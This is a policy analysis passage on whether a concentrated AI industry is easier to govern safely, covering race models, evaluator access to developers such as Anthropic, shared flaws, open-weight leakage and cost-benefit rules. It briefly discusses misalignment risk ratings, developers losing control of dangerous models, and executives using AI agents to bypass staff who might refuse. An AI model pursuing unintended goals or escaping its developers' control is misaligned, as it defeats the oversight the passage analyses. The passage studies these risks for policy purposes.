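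Many policy positions are consistent with both concern for the public and commercial self-interest. Anthropic supports limits on selling advanced chips to China on national security grounds. The limits also hold back Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Anthropic gets this benefit even if it would support the limits without it. Legislators therefore have to estimate a rule's effect on competition whether or not they trust the company that proposed it.

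Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so private documents can reveal more about their positions than public statements do. OpenAI's 2022 arguments to the EU became widely known only after Time obtained them from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

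## Whether a concentrated industry is easier or harder to govern safely

If compliance costs leave the AI industry with fewer developers, the effect on safety depends on which ones leave. A fixed compliance cost shuts out small developers long before it matters to a frontier laboratory, so the most likely result is the same few leaders with fewer challengers. Most arguments about competition and safety concern the number of leaders, which long waits for approval or for an evaluator could reduce.

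### Inspection, coordination and money for safety work

The simplest argument for having fewer developers is that qualified inspectors are scarce. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff have. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. Placing a team of that size at each of five leading developers would take 30 people, while covering all 47 developers the OECD counted would take 282.

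One organisation can also assess several leading developers at once, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But most of the 47 developers build weaker models that need lighter checks, so losing them would free fewer inspectors than the totals imply.

Coordination is also easier in a small group. If developers agree to delay a dangerous model and each has to monitor all the others, there are ten pairs to monitor with five developers and 190 with 20. A refusal on safety grounds also achieves more when nobody else can supply the product. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours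 later, though OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. One rival was enough to undercut Anthropic's refusal, so having five developers instead of 20 would not have changed the outcome.

Large profits could pay for safety work and let a developer wait when a model looks dangerous. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger internal model called Model 2, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because the company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it did not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

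Amodei also thinks a leading position helps Anthropic raise standards across the industry. He calls this strategy a "race to the top" and says it works far better when the responsible company is at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, who had criticized the company for spending heavily on faster AI research and for dropping a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei pointed to costly choices such as strong safeguards against biological misuse. Both men's examples are consistent with the strategy, because a company that believes it must lead in order to improve safety also has a reason to keep speeding up.

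### A model of the race to build the first AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out when competition makes developers careless. In their model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

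A team that wins without causing a disaster gets a value of 1, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If another team wins and succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team is now less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two are equal when:

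s = μ / (en)

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses:

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1)

If capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To beat a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is also the value it could then expect. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gives up once s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses:

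s = Δ / e

Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these formulas. The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 0.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' equations.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

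Extra teams usually raise the risk. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut their precautions and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Better information can also increase the risk. In the model, with five teams and μ at 5, making every team's capability public raises the risk from 1.3% to 22%, because a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions. This supports sending some test results to a regulator or evaluator in confidence instead of publishing them. But the information in the model covers only capability, so teams cannot check each other's precautions, which they would need to do to trust a safety agreement.

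The percentages depend on the model's strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that every team is equally hostile to every other. The model also leaves out regulators and customers who would pay more for a safer product. Real developers release AI systems every few months, and a developer that trails the leader can still do serious harm. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

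When capabilities are public, the model also implies that a barrier to entry improves safety only if it holds back the leader's closest rival. Suppose e is 0.5, the leader has a capability of 3.0 and the second team has 2.8. Because the leader is 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk, however many weaker teams there are. A rule that drives out the third, fourth and fifth teams leaves the risk at 60%, but one that pushes the second team down to 2.6 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%.

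A rule that slows a challenger without stopping it could give it more reason to cut corners on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, though they were playing a game rather than running companies.

### Fewer racing laboratories or a common rule

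A newer model can be used to compare having fewer laboratories with slowing them all down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories as they progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Getting there earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of them all.

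Slowing down gives safety research more time, which reduces the total hazard. Let V be the reduction from one more month of delay. Under Gan's main assumptions, racing laboratories stop speeding up when:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer earlier income. κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, V is about 8.3%. If a rule set the same research share for every laboratory, the target would be V = r, or 0.25%, because no laboratory could overtake another and the industry would take the whole hazard into account.

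| Situation | Time to the final stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, common rule limited to 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three laboratories, common rule without that limit | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, removing one of three laboratories lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule that delays all three by a year lowers it by 28 points. So, in the model, a government can get more safety from a binding limit on speed than from losing a competitor, and customers can still choose among three suppliers. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. Gan also concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it leaves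 each company free to choose its speed.

The 75% starting point comes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, not from a measurement. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the risk, to 3.8%. A more serious limitation is that the model covers only domestic laboratories, since a common rule in the United States would do less to lower the risk if Chinese developers kept racing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also makes an international agreement harder to reach because it encourages secrecy and hinders joint safety research.

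### When outsiders depend on the developer for evidence

A regulator can inspect five developers more closely than 50, but it may know only what those five choose to show it. Anthropic, which METR reviewed in 2026, is an example. The company's August risk report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Outsiders also learned, because Anthropic disclosed it, that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

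Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

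Access then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Under the new terms, Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check much of the evidence for them.

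Competition is part of the reason for this secrecy, so a developer with fewer rivals might have less reason to be secretive. But a regulator also learns by comparing developers. If one says a safeguard is impossible or too expensive, another may already be using it. A regulator with only one developer to oversee couldn't make that comparison and would have to employ people who could judge the claim themselves. Those people are easiest to find at the developer, which makes the regulator even more dependent on it.

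This supports a strong right of access more than a particular number of firms, because twenty secretive developers would be harder to oversee than three that had to open their records.

### Suppliers that a government needs

A government may hesitate to stop a developer whose models run its hospitals, tax office and armed forces. The events of 2026 only partly support this worry. In June the government was willing to disrupt leading developers by ordering restrictions on foreign access, and it had to deal with only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

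But the order was brief and concerned foreign access, so it does not show that officials would keep a model off the market for a year if their own departments relied on it. The dispute over Claude is more revealing, because the Defense Department had more power when it could replace one supplier with another that was ready. It used that power against a company that wanted tighter limits on how its models could be used. Having several suppliers can therefore help a government punish careful developers as well as unsafe ones.

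Dependence on a model also builds up gradually. If replacing the model would cost a hospital $2 million and a regulator estimates that a suspected fault would cause $1 million of harm there, stopping the model looks like a mistake each time. The developer then has less reason to fix faults quickly. Tested backup suppliers would lower the replacement cost and make the regulator's threat to stop the model believable again.

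### Shared flaws and the loss of open models

When many organisations use the same model, they share its faults. Suppose 100 hospitals depend on AI, and each supplier has a 1% chance a year of a serious flaw that disables its model. With one supplier, there is a 1% chance that all 100 hospitals lose their AI at once. With ten suppliers serving ten hospitals each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one group loses its AI, but almost no chance that all of them do. In both cases, an average of one hospital a year loses its AI.

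Concentration makes failures rarer but larger. Rare, large failures are worse than frequent, small ones when people rely on having an alternative. Patients can normally go to another hospital when theirs has a problem, for example, but this doesn't help if both hospitals use the same AI system and it fails. Having ten suppliers instead of one reduces this risk less than it might seem, because developers train on similar data with similar methods, and several may build on the same open-weight model.

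Concentration can reduce the risk of a catastrophe that starts inside a laboratory. If each developer of a dangerous model has an independent 1% chance of losing control of it, and one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is about 10% with ten developers and 1% with one. A regulator worried about loss of control could therefore reasonably want fewer suppliers than one worried about hospital failures.

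Rules that shut out open-weight developers would also deprive outside researchers of some of their best material. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings and repeat an experiment on the same version. Access to a closed model usually allows neither, and the company can withdraw it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, while researchers and startups argue that broad access is essential for scientific progress. The outlet also points out that closed laboratories stand to benefit from tighter scrutiny of open ones, although that does not make the warning wrong.

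### Unreleased models and power in few hands

Researchers and customers may not have access to the most capable models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) says both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

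OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which supports Anthropic's point. The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot judge how representative they are, but both companies accept in their replies that the problem is serious.

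Internal use also affects competition. Suppose a regulator blocks a model's release for six months but lets its developer keep using it. If the model speeds up the developer's research by 20%, the developer gains more than a month of extra progress while rivals and customers wait for access. The approval rule would then increase that developer's lead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A rule that covers internal use would limit both the danger and the developer's head start.

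Keeping the best models inside two or three companies would also give a few executives unusual power. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2023 Yoshua Bengio called control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem", after the technology's existential risks. A leader who wants to misuse a large organisation normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse or talk to a journalist, as the employees in Mills's report did. If AI agents did most of the work, the leader would need fewer people.

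A second developer with equally good models could help detect such misuse or defend against it, but its leaders might also misuse their own models. Adding developers therefore spreads power but does not reliably reduce the chance of abuse, which also depends on whether boards, courts and regulators can see what happens inside each company and intervene.

### Leakage to foreign and open-weight models

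A rule can reduce the number of domestic developers without reducing the number of models people use. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days behind the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early December 2026. If a strict US rule led Amazon to stop publishing its weights, users could switch to the more capable Chinese model, and the American regulator would lose a developer it could inspect and fine.

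Whether a rule still improves safety on average depends on how many users leave. Suppose it reduces the risk per user of domestic models by a fraction k, and a fraction ℓ of users move to foreign models that are m times as risky as the domestic ones were before the rule. Total risk falls if:

ℓ < k / (k + m − 1)

If the rule halves the risk from domestic models, and foreign models are 1.5 times as risky as domestic ones were before the rule, it helps as long as fewer than half of users switch to foreign models. If foreign models are three times as risky, it helps only if fewer than a fifth switch.

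An average can mislead when one malicious user could cause a disaster, because that user will look for the most useful model with the weakest safeguards, wherever it comes from. Restricting Ergo would do little to stop someone who could download Kimi instead, unless Kimi were worse at the dangerous task. Restrictions on the best closed models can still provide time to fix software flaws before an open model catches up. That takes about three months on Raschka's general measure and six to seven months on Epoch AI's measure for cybersecurity.

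Governments can limit leakage by regulating the use of a model as well as its development. Hassabis's plan would eventually apply the same tests to foreign and open-weight frontier models in the US market. Banks and hospitals would mostly obey such a rule, and hosting sites could remove models that failed the tests. Individuals could still copy the files, so the rule would protect ordinary customers better than it would stop criminals.

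Openness could also reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings about capability at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by a common rule. Actual open-weight releases are far from this ideal because they come late, often leave out how the developer trained the model, and help foreign rivals as much as domestic ones.

### How strict to make a rule

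A weak rule may keep the market open while leaving the worst risks uncovered. To choose between a lighter rule and a stricter one, a regulator can compare the extra harm avoided with the extra cost to competition. The stricter rule is worth having if:

(p₁ − p₂) × D > C₂ − C₁

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly chances of a catastrophe under the lighter and stricter rules, and D is the damage it would do. C₁ and C₂ are the yearly costs of each rule to the public, such as higher prices and products that never appear. If the stricter rule lowers the chance from 0.15% to 0.10% and costs an extra $1 billion a year, it is worth having when the catastrophe would do more than $2 trillion of damage. If leakage cancels a third of the safety benefit, that threshold rises to $3 trillion.

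Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely. If the true reduction could be ten times larger or smaller than 0.05 percentage points, the break-even damage could be anywhere from $200 billion to $20 trillion. Concentration also affects both sides of the comparison. Having fewer leaders might lower p₂ by reducing the pressure to race, but shared flaws or weaker oversight might raise it.

The formula is more useful for comparing individual duties than for judging a whole law. In the earlier example of review delays, a six-month wait cost a newcomer $250 million more than a 30-day wait. If the tests take 30 days, the other five months add safety only if examiners use them to find more problems. A duty to list copyrighted works may be fair to authors, but it prevents no catastrophe. The harm it avoids is much smaller, so the same loss of competition is harder to justify.

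A government can repeal a rule that proves too strict, though developers that closed may not return and the leading ones may lobby to keep it. If a rule is too weak, it may allow a catastrophe that cannot be undone. This difference favours accepting some loss of competition to control the most dangerous models, especially where the alternative is to wait for proof of harm. The argument is much weaker for ordinary applications, where a regulator can start with a light rule, watch for accidents and tighten it later.
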